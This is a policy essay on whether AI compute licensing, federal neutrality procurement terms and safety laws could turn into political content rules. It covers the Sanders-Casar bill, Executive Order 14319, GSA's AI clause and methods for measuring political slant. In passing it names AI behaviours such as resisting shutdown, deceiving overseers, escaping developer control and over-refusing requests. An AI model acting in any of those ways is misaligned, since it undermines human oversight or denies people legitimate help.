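American broadcasting offers a better example of drift. Congress set up federal radio licensing in 1927, largely because stations were drowning out one another. The law expressly barred the licensing authority from censoring stations, though it did require them to treat rival candidates equally. By 1949 the Federal Communications Commission had adopted the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. The Supreme Court later upheld the doctrine on the ground that frequencies were scarce, an argument Barthold calls "poppycock", and the commission abandoned it in 1987. A control introduced largely to solve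 a technical problem thus led to a content rule, despite the law's ban on censorship. Officials could one day make the same scarcity argument about chips, although chips, unlike radio spectrum, can be manufactured.

### The 2026 superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a much stronger licensing regime than any in current American law. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.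 The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and the 20,000-chip data center from the previous section would reach it in about two weeks.

The Casar and Sanders bill to ban artificial superintelligence would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI.

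The published accounts of the bill describe no power over political content. In the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of some, such as carrying out cyberattacks or resisting shutdown, none of which depends on a model's opinions.

Two phrases come closer to covering speech. The ban extends to systems with "precursor" traits, and Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans as one of them. AI researchers usually use "deceive" to mean that a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it. But a broad reading would cover any model that can write a convincing lie, and an official would then have to decide which statements were lies. The sponsors' summary also counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. A model that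 criticizes the government falls far short of that definition, which requires the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment. But governments have often accused their critics of "undermining" them, so a narrower word would be safer.

The bill's breadth gives the critics a better argument than either phrase does. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill defines a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The list includes the abilities to hack into computers and automate AI research, which the sponsors have said current models have. If the bill made every leading model illegal, the department would have to choose whom to pursue. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and reckless violations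 would count as well as deliberate ones. Developers would therefore have good reason to avoid offending the department on any subject, including politics.

Casar replies that no other industry gets to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would leave many AI systems alone. Drug companies also need approval before they sell a drug, and that approval depends on trials. The department could work the same way if its rules named specific tests and it published the results. The bill therefore supports the premises about discretion and vague harms, but it does not show that anyone intends to regulate opinions.

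An earlier U.S. Senate bill from Sanders, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would restrict compute directly by stopping new construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. "Dangers" could mean almost anything, but Congress would have to define them in a public vote, which gives officials less discretion than a charter would.

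### What would count against the critics

There is already some evidence against the critics. The United States has had controls on advanced chips since October 2022, under both a Democratic and a Republican administration, and the published rules still contained no political conditions in 2026. Critics can fairly answer that the rules mostly concern foreign buyers, whose chatbots few American voters use, and that individual licenses are confidential. A domestic licensing regime would test the critics' claim much better, especially if the government had to publish the conditions of each license.

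Researchers could also measure early compliance. They could ask the leading chatbots the same thousand political questions every month and record when officials threaten a developer's supply of compute. If the critics are right, chatbots from developers that depend on licensed compute should move further toward the officials' views after a threat than chatbots from developers the officials can't reach. Asking the same questions of a downloaded model, whose parameters stay fixed, would show how much the answers vary by chance. If several serious threats produced no such difference, the premise about early compliance would probably be wrong.

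The critics expect a cloud company to drop an AI developer as a customer when an official pressures it to. They would have to explain any case in which the company refused, the developer's service kept running, and neither lost a license afterwards.

They would also have to show that compute controls make governments more likely to interfere with models' answers. China's chatbot rules don't depend on such controls, and neither would the GUARD Act. If governments with compute controls interfere no more often than similar governments without them, then something else is causing the interference, and removing the controls would not protect speech.

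Finally, the prediction needs a deadline, because a claim that abuse will happen eventually can't be refuted. A reasonable deadline would be the second change of party in the White House under a domestic licensing regime. If the license conditions had been public throughout and chatbots' answers had not shifted with the party in power, at least one of the critics' premises would have been wrong.

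## The case for neutrality terms in models the government buys or supplies with compute

A government that buys a chatbot needs some way to choose one, and supporters of neutrality terms think political even-handedness is a fair standard. Their proposal is less restrictive than conditions on every chip, because a company that rejects the terms can still sell to everyone else.

The main text is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed that July. It directs agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool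 that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

### The buyer's argument

Trump's argument is mainly that an agency will get worse answers if it relies on a model trained to put a social aim ahead of accuracy. Besides the historical pictures that embarrassed Google, the order mentions a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order concedes that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market, but in Trump's view the government has a duty as a buyer to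 avoid models that sacrifice truth to an agenda.

The case for neutrality terms is strongest when the government uses a model to communicate with the public. A chatbot on the Social Security website serves voters of both parties, who can't get their benefits anywhere else. Federal law already limits the partisan activities of the officials who would otherwise answer their questions, and few people would object to a similar standard for the software. The case is weaker for a tool that writes code or sorts invoices, because political opinions would rarely come up.

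The order's wording also favors one side, since it names DEI as a dogma but no conservative equivalent. Its description of DEI in AI includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a historian at the housing department asked a model about redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighborhoods, a truthful answer could hardly avoid systemic racism. A sensible official would read the order as forbidding manipulation and allowing discussion, but a cautious vendor can't be sure that every official will read it that way.

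But in the order, Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets agencies' buying policy, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgments. A vendor could do this by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Read this way, the principle resembles a labeling rule that a developer with a declared slant could meet, though an agency could still choose a rival's model.

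### What vendors have to show

On December 11, 2025, OMB's director turned the order into instructions in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. It covers every language model an agency buys, whatever its intended use.

Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

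- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Most large developers already publish nearly all of this, so the minimum costs them little.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for what the memo calls enhanced transparency. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, the training steps that affect accuracy, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vendors may also have to disclose any training done abroad and any change they made to comply with rules other than the US federal government's, which would include California's and the European Union's. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding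 a model's parameters where possible.

Under the memo, agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. The label may also expose a vendor that promises neutrality but privately doubts it to liability under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to a payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties.

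The memo doesn't bind national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. It also doesn't govern rules for private uses of AI, or a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source license, but they should still check those models against the principles. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would then have the same duty with less guidance.

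The memo mostly calls for documents and sets no test or passing score. It also notes that a reseller may know little about how a developer trained the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, went further.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft standard contract clause from March, would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed both principles. It would also have given the government a license to use the model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The Pentagon similarly demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models, a demand covered in a later section.

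The draft's ban on refusals could have conflicted with its ban on partisanship. Many developers keep a model politically neutral by training it to decline when a user asks which candidate deserves to win. Declining is a discretionary policy, so it could have violated the ban on refusals.

GSA dropped the refusal ban and the "any lawful purpose" license in a revised draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the two drafts and find that only the bias terms became stricter. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model complied with them. The June draft no longer named DEI, but it listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and the system prompt.

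Both drafts allowed the government to test a model at any time with questions the vendor hadn't seen. Secrecy keeps a developer from training the model to answer only the test questions, but it also keeps the vendor from preparing for the test or easily disputing the result. In March, GSA reserved the right never to reveal its methods. The June draft made the procedure fairer, even though it made the duty stricter. GSA agreed to reveal its methods if an agency used a finding of bias against the contractor. According to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate for cause.

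GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognize that developers and government customers share responsibility for what a model does.

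GSA conceded much of this. It announced the final text on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. GSA removed the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgments and most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
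|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | "Ensure" both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal methods | At any time, with methods revealed if the government acts on a finding of bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
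| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

On a $2 million order, a contractor would now owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs, the expense of taking a model out of service. A large developer can bear that, but it could be serious for a small reseller that had no say in how the model was trained.

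The clause applies when the government buys AI, and mostly exempts contractors' internal tools. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual buying rules that doesn't require formal rulemaking. In its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow, so the wording may change again. Trump's order also still binds other agencies. Harper (2026) reported on October 23, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that the Defense Department's head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders a memo to support the truth-seeking and neutrality directives.

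### How researchers measure slant

An agency testing a model for neutrality has to express neutrality as a number. The usual method is the prompt pair, which Vought's memo also mentions. A tester makes the same request twice with the politics reversed, such as for a speech supporting a higher minimum wage and then for one opposing it. A grader compares the answers. If one speech is eloquent and the other is short, grudging and full of warnings, the pair shows slant. The grader is usually another language model, because human graders are slower and more expensive.

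Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and measured how often a model treated both sides alike. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic wrote the prompts and used a Claude model as the main grader, which is a conflict of interest. But it released the test for others to run and reported that a GPT-5 grader agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of the answers they compared.

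OpenAI took a different approach a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Its testers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than the models before it. The models were least objective when answering strongly worded liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, largely because most people ask about other subjects.

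Researchers outside the companies have used human judges. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and those of Elon Musk's xAI second, although Musk has promoted xAI's models as an alternative to "woke" AI. A later xAI model scored 96% on Anthropic's test, among the best results. The two tests used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but an agency could pass or fail the same company depending on which method it chose.

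A model's political answers also depend on how the question is asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a well-known political quiz. The models answered differently when they were not forced to choose an option, and small changes in wording could also alter the result. A quiz score may therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes when an official asks it to summarize a bill.

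No method settles which questions deserve equal treatment. A fair model should write equally good speeches for and against a higher minimum wage, but it should not give equal support to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism, because the evidence is on one side and the truth-seeking principle requires the model to say so. Someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides and which have a correct answer, and the parties disagree about that for many subjects in American politics.

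### What a pass mark does

Suppose that an agency tests a model with 500 prompt pairs and allows slant in at most 5% of them, which is 25 pairs. Suppose also that the model's true rate is 4%, meaning that it would show slant in 4% of all the pairs the agency might have chosen. The model complies, and on average the test will find

500 × 0.04 = 20 slanted pairs.

But the number varies with the choice of pairs. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is

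√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4.

The compliant model will therefore get a result of 26 or more in about one run in ten. If the agency tests it four times a year with new pairs, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once that year. A model with a true rate of 6% should fail, but it will pass about one run in five.

A bigger test solves this. With 5,000 pairs, the 4% model would fail fewer than one run in a thousand. But more pairs don't help if the grader is wrong. Suppose that it catches every slanted pair but also flags 2% of the fair ones. It will then report a rate of

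0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 5.9%.

The compliant model now fails nearly four in five runs of the 500-pair test and almost every run of the larger one. An error rate of 2% would be very good for a political judgment. Anthropic said human graders in one of its earlier evaluations agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

These numbers explain why companies cared so much about the word "ensure". A contractor that must ensure neutrality may be in breach whenever its model fails a test, but one that must only make reasonable efforts can defend itself by showing how it trained and checked the model. The numbers also show how much power an unpublished pass mark gives an official. The March draft let the government choose the benchmarks and did not specify how much slant was too much, so an official who wanted to fail a particular company could have lowered the threshold from 5% to 3% without changing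 the contract.

### What critics still object to

The final clause relieved many critics of the earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Tillipman thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists the principles.

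Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test models for bias. She objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what is ideological, and an official could use it to exclude a company for content he dislikes. If a veteran asks a chatbot how to claim a pension and it adds that Congress ought to raise pensions, nearly everyone would call the addition unsolicited and ideological. But if a park ranger asks about a record heat wave and the chatbot mentions that greenhouse gases make heat waves more likely, officials would disagree about whether it was giving useful background or pushing an agenda.

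The app developers' group ACT (2026) raised a related concern about the June draft, asking GSA to make clear that the principles didn't cover ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data. Every developer must decide how much to rely on newspapers, scientific journals or internet forums, and each choice slightly affects the political slant of the model's answers, whether or not anyone intends it.

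The government can answer that contracts are full of words such as "reasonable" and "satisfactory", and that buyers and sellers usually manage to agree on what they mean. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had criticized the principles, told Will that the shortened clause left less opportunity for "political weaponization". He still thought an official could use it to force a vendor's hand. Both judgments seem right to me—

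the clause gives officials fewer vague words to stretch, but it also lets them suspend a model at any time.

The other objection is that terms written for government models will change the models everyone else uses. Training a large model is so expensive that developers tend to sell versions of the same one to all their customers. The order covers how developers build a model, and the clause in force calls for contractors to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" it for accuracy and objectivity. A company that adjusts its training to suit a federal buyer may therefore also supply the adjusted model to schoolchildren and journalists.

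How far this happens depends on what a vendor changes. A vendor can write one system prompt for federal users and another for the public at almost no cost. Under GSA's March draft, a model would have been tested "as deployed and configured for government users", which would allow for such a split. If the vendor changed the training data instead, it would need a second model to keep the federal and public versions separate.

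The direct financial pressure from a government contract can be small. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, which is too little income to be a reason to retrain its models. A company may still want later contracts and the government's goodwill.

There is little evidence of spillover so far. The order may have influenced OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published their slant tests within four months of it. But OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to explain much of the improvement over earlier models. Both companies also had commercial reasons to avoid annoying half their American users. A better test would compare the public and federal versions of a vendor's model over several years and check whether the public one changed whenever the contract terms did.

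### What the Constitution lets a buyer demand

American courts ask whether a neutrality term is an unconstitutional condition, meaning a requirement to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit. Nobody has a right to a federal contract, but the government may not use contracts to suppress speech that it couldn't ban directly.

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the strongest precedent for the administration. Congress paid for family-planning clinics, and federal rules barred the staff of funded projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the rules 5–4. It reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for another, and that a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program with its own money. An agency that orders a neutral chatbot for its website is similarly paying for a particular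 service, and the vendor can offer a different chatbot elsewhere.

The Court limited what the government can require of groups it funds in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement for the American groups that sued, by six votes to two. It held that the government may define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program. A contract that required a company's public chatbot to be neutral would probably fail for this reason.

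The hard case is a vendor with only one model. The agency would say it is only describing the product it wants, and the vendor would reply that it can't supply that product without changing what it tells the public. Since the clinics' freedom to run separate programs mattered so much in *Rust*, a court might well ask how easily the vendor could make a separate version for the government. The administration has a strong case if a system prompt is enough, but the vendor's case improves considerably if the model would have to be retrained.

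In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work because of their speech, though judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a customer. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a county in Kansas and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. An AI developer that lost a contract after its chief executive criticized the president could rely on this case. The Court left open whether the same protection covers a company bidding for its first contract.

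A vendor would have difficulty proving retaliation, because the agency can defend itself by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. A failed neutrality test would be convenient evidence for that defense. The 4% model in the earlier example fails one run in ten by chance alone, so an official who kept testing would soon have a failure to cite. The vendor would need the questions, the grades and the results of the other runs to show what had happened.

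Vagueness may be more of a practical problem than a legal one. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), artists challenged a law that told a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants. The Supreme Court upheld the law, tolerating much vaguer language in a law that awards funding than it would in one that threatens punishment. A vagueness challenge to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is therefore harder to win, at least until an agency uses the phrase to penalize a particular view.

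### Computing time from the government

The case for letting the government set neutrality terms as a buyer applies poorly to computing time it gives researchers. An agency uses a model it buys for its own work, but a researcher given computing time keeps the resulting model and may use it to speak to other people.

*Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) is a closer case. The university paid outside printers to produce student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine. The Court held, five to four, that a public university that funds a range of private views can't exclude one because of its viewpoint. Giving a developer computing time is roughly like paying a student group's printer. If a program gives computing time to all kinds of researchers, a rule against models with a particular political outlook would be hard to defend. The government could be much more selective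 in a program set up to build one tool for its own use, such as a weather forecasting model.

Public compute programs mostly choose people and projects by eligibility, technical merit and purpose. None of the four large programs in the United States, Britain, India and the European Union is known to require a model to take a political position, but each has some connection to content rules.

The US National Science Foundation, which runs the National AI Research Resource, announced in April 2025 that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech and advance a "preferred narrative" on public questions. Supporters see this as protecting speech, while the researchers who lost grants see it as political control over what they may study. The rule applies to the subject and purpose of research, not to a model's answers.

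Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. A network called Janet connects British universities, and its acceptable use policy has long prohibited "offensive, obscene or indecent" material, except in properly supervised, lawful research. This broad content rule predates modern chatbots. Few people seem to have noticed it, perhaps because the exception covers most of what researchers do.

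India's government subsidizes chips for start-ups and has chosen several companies to build national models with them. Ministers want these models to reflect Indian languages and culture, partly because this makes them more useful in a country with 22 officially recognized languages. In February 2024, after Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, a minister said the answer had broken Indian law. The ministry that now decides who gets the subsidized chips responded within days by advising companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models. It did not tie this advice to the chips, and it withdrew the part about permission two weeks later.

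The European Union opened its public supercomputers to AI start-ups in 2024 under a regulation meant to promote "trustworthy" AI. The ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019 list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The guidelines are voluntary, and that requirement is mainly about avoiding unfair bias and making AI systems accessible to everyone, including disabled people. Still, a start-up that advertised its work on diversity when it applied for European computing time might have to explain the same work to an American agency that asked, under Vought's memo, how it had kept ideology out of its model.

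## Where a safety duty becomes a rule on content

Neutrality terms bind only developers that sell to a government or take its support, while safety duties can bind every large developer. Many of these duties already concern what a model says. A law that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to produce nerve gas is a content rule, and few people object to it. It is harder to say whether officials can enforce such rules without also having to judge opinions.

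### What a grader has to know

The answer depends on what a grader must establish before failing a model.

| Duty | What the grader must establish | Where an opinion comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse weapons instructions | Whether the answer would help someone build or use the weapon | Hardly ever |
| Refuse child-abuse material | Whether it shows or describes the sexual abuse of a child | Rarely, mostly over fiction |
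| Avoid encouraging self-harm | Whether the answer supplies a method or urges a person to use it | Sometimes, as with assisted dying |
| Avoid manipulation | Whether the model changes people's minds by improper means | Often, in deciding what is improper |
| Avoid disinformation | Whether a statement is false and meant to deceive | Whenever the facts are in dispute |

Chemists should agree on whether a recipe for nerve gas would work, whatever their politics. They may disagree about how much a model adds to what is already in textbooks, but testers can measure that by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. Child-abuse material is also fairly easy to identify, because the law defines it mainly by what it shows and companies can match images against digital fingerprints of known material.

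How a chatbot should handle self-harm is mostly a question for clinicians. A 2025 California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. The right response to a user who asks for a lethal dose is clear. But a rule against "promoting" suicide might also cover a chatbot that, when asked, argues that terminally ill people should have a legal right to die, which is one side of a political debate.

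Disinformation usually means falsehoods spread to deceive, while misinformation also includes honest mistakes. Anyone can check whether a chatbot gave voters the wrong polling date. But before marking an answer that calls an election unfair, a grader has to work out whether it relies on a false claim about the count, a true claim about campaign money, or a theory of what fairness requires.

### Six words in the 2024 cloud proposal

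In January 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed that American cloud companies report any foreign customer training a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could serve malicious cyber activity. Most of the definition's examples of what such a model could aid or automate were about hacking, such as finding software vulnerabilities, flooding a website with traffic and controlling an attack remotely, but they also included "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation".

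That item fits badly with the rest of the rule. Elsewhere, the department defined malicious cyber-enabled activities as ones that seek to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them, which a false article about a candidate does not do. An official could have read the item as covering only falsehoods that help a hacker, such as a fake warning from a bank's security team, but it would then have added little, because the list already covered such tricks under "social engineering attacks". The item adds much more if the ability to write falsehoods is enough by itself. The notice's discussion of the definition repeats the item's words without explaining them.

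Suppose that a Canadian publisher had rented American chips to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of novels and newspapers, and that the model couldn't write code. The cloud company would have had to work through four questions:

1. Is the customer foreign? The publisher is, so the rule applies. An American publisher would have been exempt.
2. Could the model aid a listed activity? It can write a false news story, so on the broad reading it could. The publisher's plans are irrelevant, because the test concerns the model's technical capability and not the customer's motives, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* points out.
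3. Does the model meet the technical conditions? The department had yet to publish these.
4. Does the cloud company know? "Knowledge" included having reason to believe, and deliberately avoiding the facts was no defense.

The technical conditions would have decided the matter. The department wrote that they might include the amount of compute used in training, and Biden's 2023 order had set a stopgap until it chose them: more than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At the peak speed of an H100 chip, a cluster of that size would need

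10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The publisher's training run would use only

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a seventeenth of the threshold. Under the stopgap the cloud company would have had nothing to report, and the words about disinformation would have made no difference.

The department had to update the technical conditions as technology changed, and Biden's order already set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Because the definition included disinformation, a future Secretary could have justified a lower threshold for models trained on news or social media posts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover any sufficiently large model if the technical conditions didn't narrow it.

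### What a report would have led to

The cloud company would have had 15 days to send the department the customer's identifying details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates of the training run and the type of chip. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model from theft. The company would not initially have had to send any training text, prompts or answers. The department could then have asked for more information about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", a phrase broad enough to include questions about propaganda.

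A report would not have triggered a test of the model, and the customer would not have needed permission to continue. The proposal would have let the Secretary bar foreign customers from American clouds or set conditions on their accounts, but only on reasonable grounds to believe that a person or a country's customers were using those clouds for malicious cyber activity. That power used the narrower definition, the one about compromising computers, so it would not have covered a customer whose model could merely write falsehoods. The Secretary would have had to consult at least six other senior officials and publish the reasons, and each measure would have lapsed after a year unless the Secretary renewed it.

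After assessing a cloud company's compliance, the department could also take the less formal step of recommending ways to reduce the risk that foreigners would use the company's chips to train a model in the reportable category, which included the item on disinformation. The company didn't have to follow the advice, but the proposal listed failure to do so among the signs of risk that could prompt another assessment. That part of the text also didn't require the department to publish its recommendations. An official who disliked a foreign customer's model could therefore have used recommendations and further assessments to put pressure on the customer's cloud provider, without using the power to bar anyone.

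### What the public comments objected to

The department received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and the definition of a large AI model was one of the disputed points.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, the civil liberties group that later criticized the neutrality principles, addressed the disinformation item most directly. CDT (2024) argued that including disinformation and social engineering would extend the rule to models that can produce text or images, even if they can't write software. That would cover nearly every generative model, and CDT couldn't see which large model would be left out. It also argued that the reports would make cloud companies break the Stored Communications Act, which generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a company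 hands over its customers' records.

The software trade group BSA (2024) objected that the rule presumed a cloud company could tell whether a customer's training might result in misinformation, when it normally can't see the customer's data. BSA asked for a plain threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. It admitted that this would catch some harmless models and miss some powerful small ones, but thought it more objective than the department's criteria. It also suggested that foreign customers report their own compute to the government, so that the cloud company would only have to check that they had reported. That would protect privacy better, but it would also create a checkpoint that a government could later use to demand proof of something else.

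Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found the definition too broad, in their case because most recent language models can write code. They said the department had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models when so much of the harm depends on how people use them. They noted that a foreign hacker could download an existing model, as criminals had already done with Meta's Llama 2.

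None of these three comments called the disinformation item a threat to free speech. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) mentions online free speech in its full title, but its arguments are about privacy and warrantless disclosure. The commenters may have had little reason to raise free speech, since the reports covered only foreigners and required no information about a model's answers. They objected mainly that the item was broad and hard to apply, so a clearer version might have met less resistance.

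The U.S. Department of Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal. President Trump's repeal of Biden's order removed the instruction to require reports on AI training, but the identity checks were based mainly on a separate order that Trump had signed in the last days of his first term.

### Catastrophe in California, manipulation in Europe

Later laws show that legislators can leave disinformation out of the definition. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level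 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people to refuse a vaccine would not meet this definition, even if many of them died, because persuasion is not on the list. The law does count theft by false pretenses, so a chatbot that stole $1 billion by pretending to be a bank would qualify. SB 53 therefore covers lies when they amount to an established crime. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, such as in an encyclopedia article.

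New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, through the same four kinds of weapons or through conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state made disinformation a category of harm.

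The European Union chose a broader definition. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the act's preamble lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among the possible risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply and names four risks that every signatory must assess. Three of them, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, are close to those on the American lists. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

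A signatory has to decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, test its model, and hold back the release if the risk is too high. The code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation.

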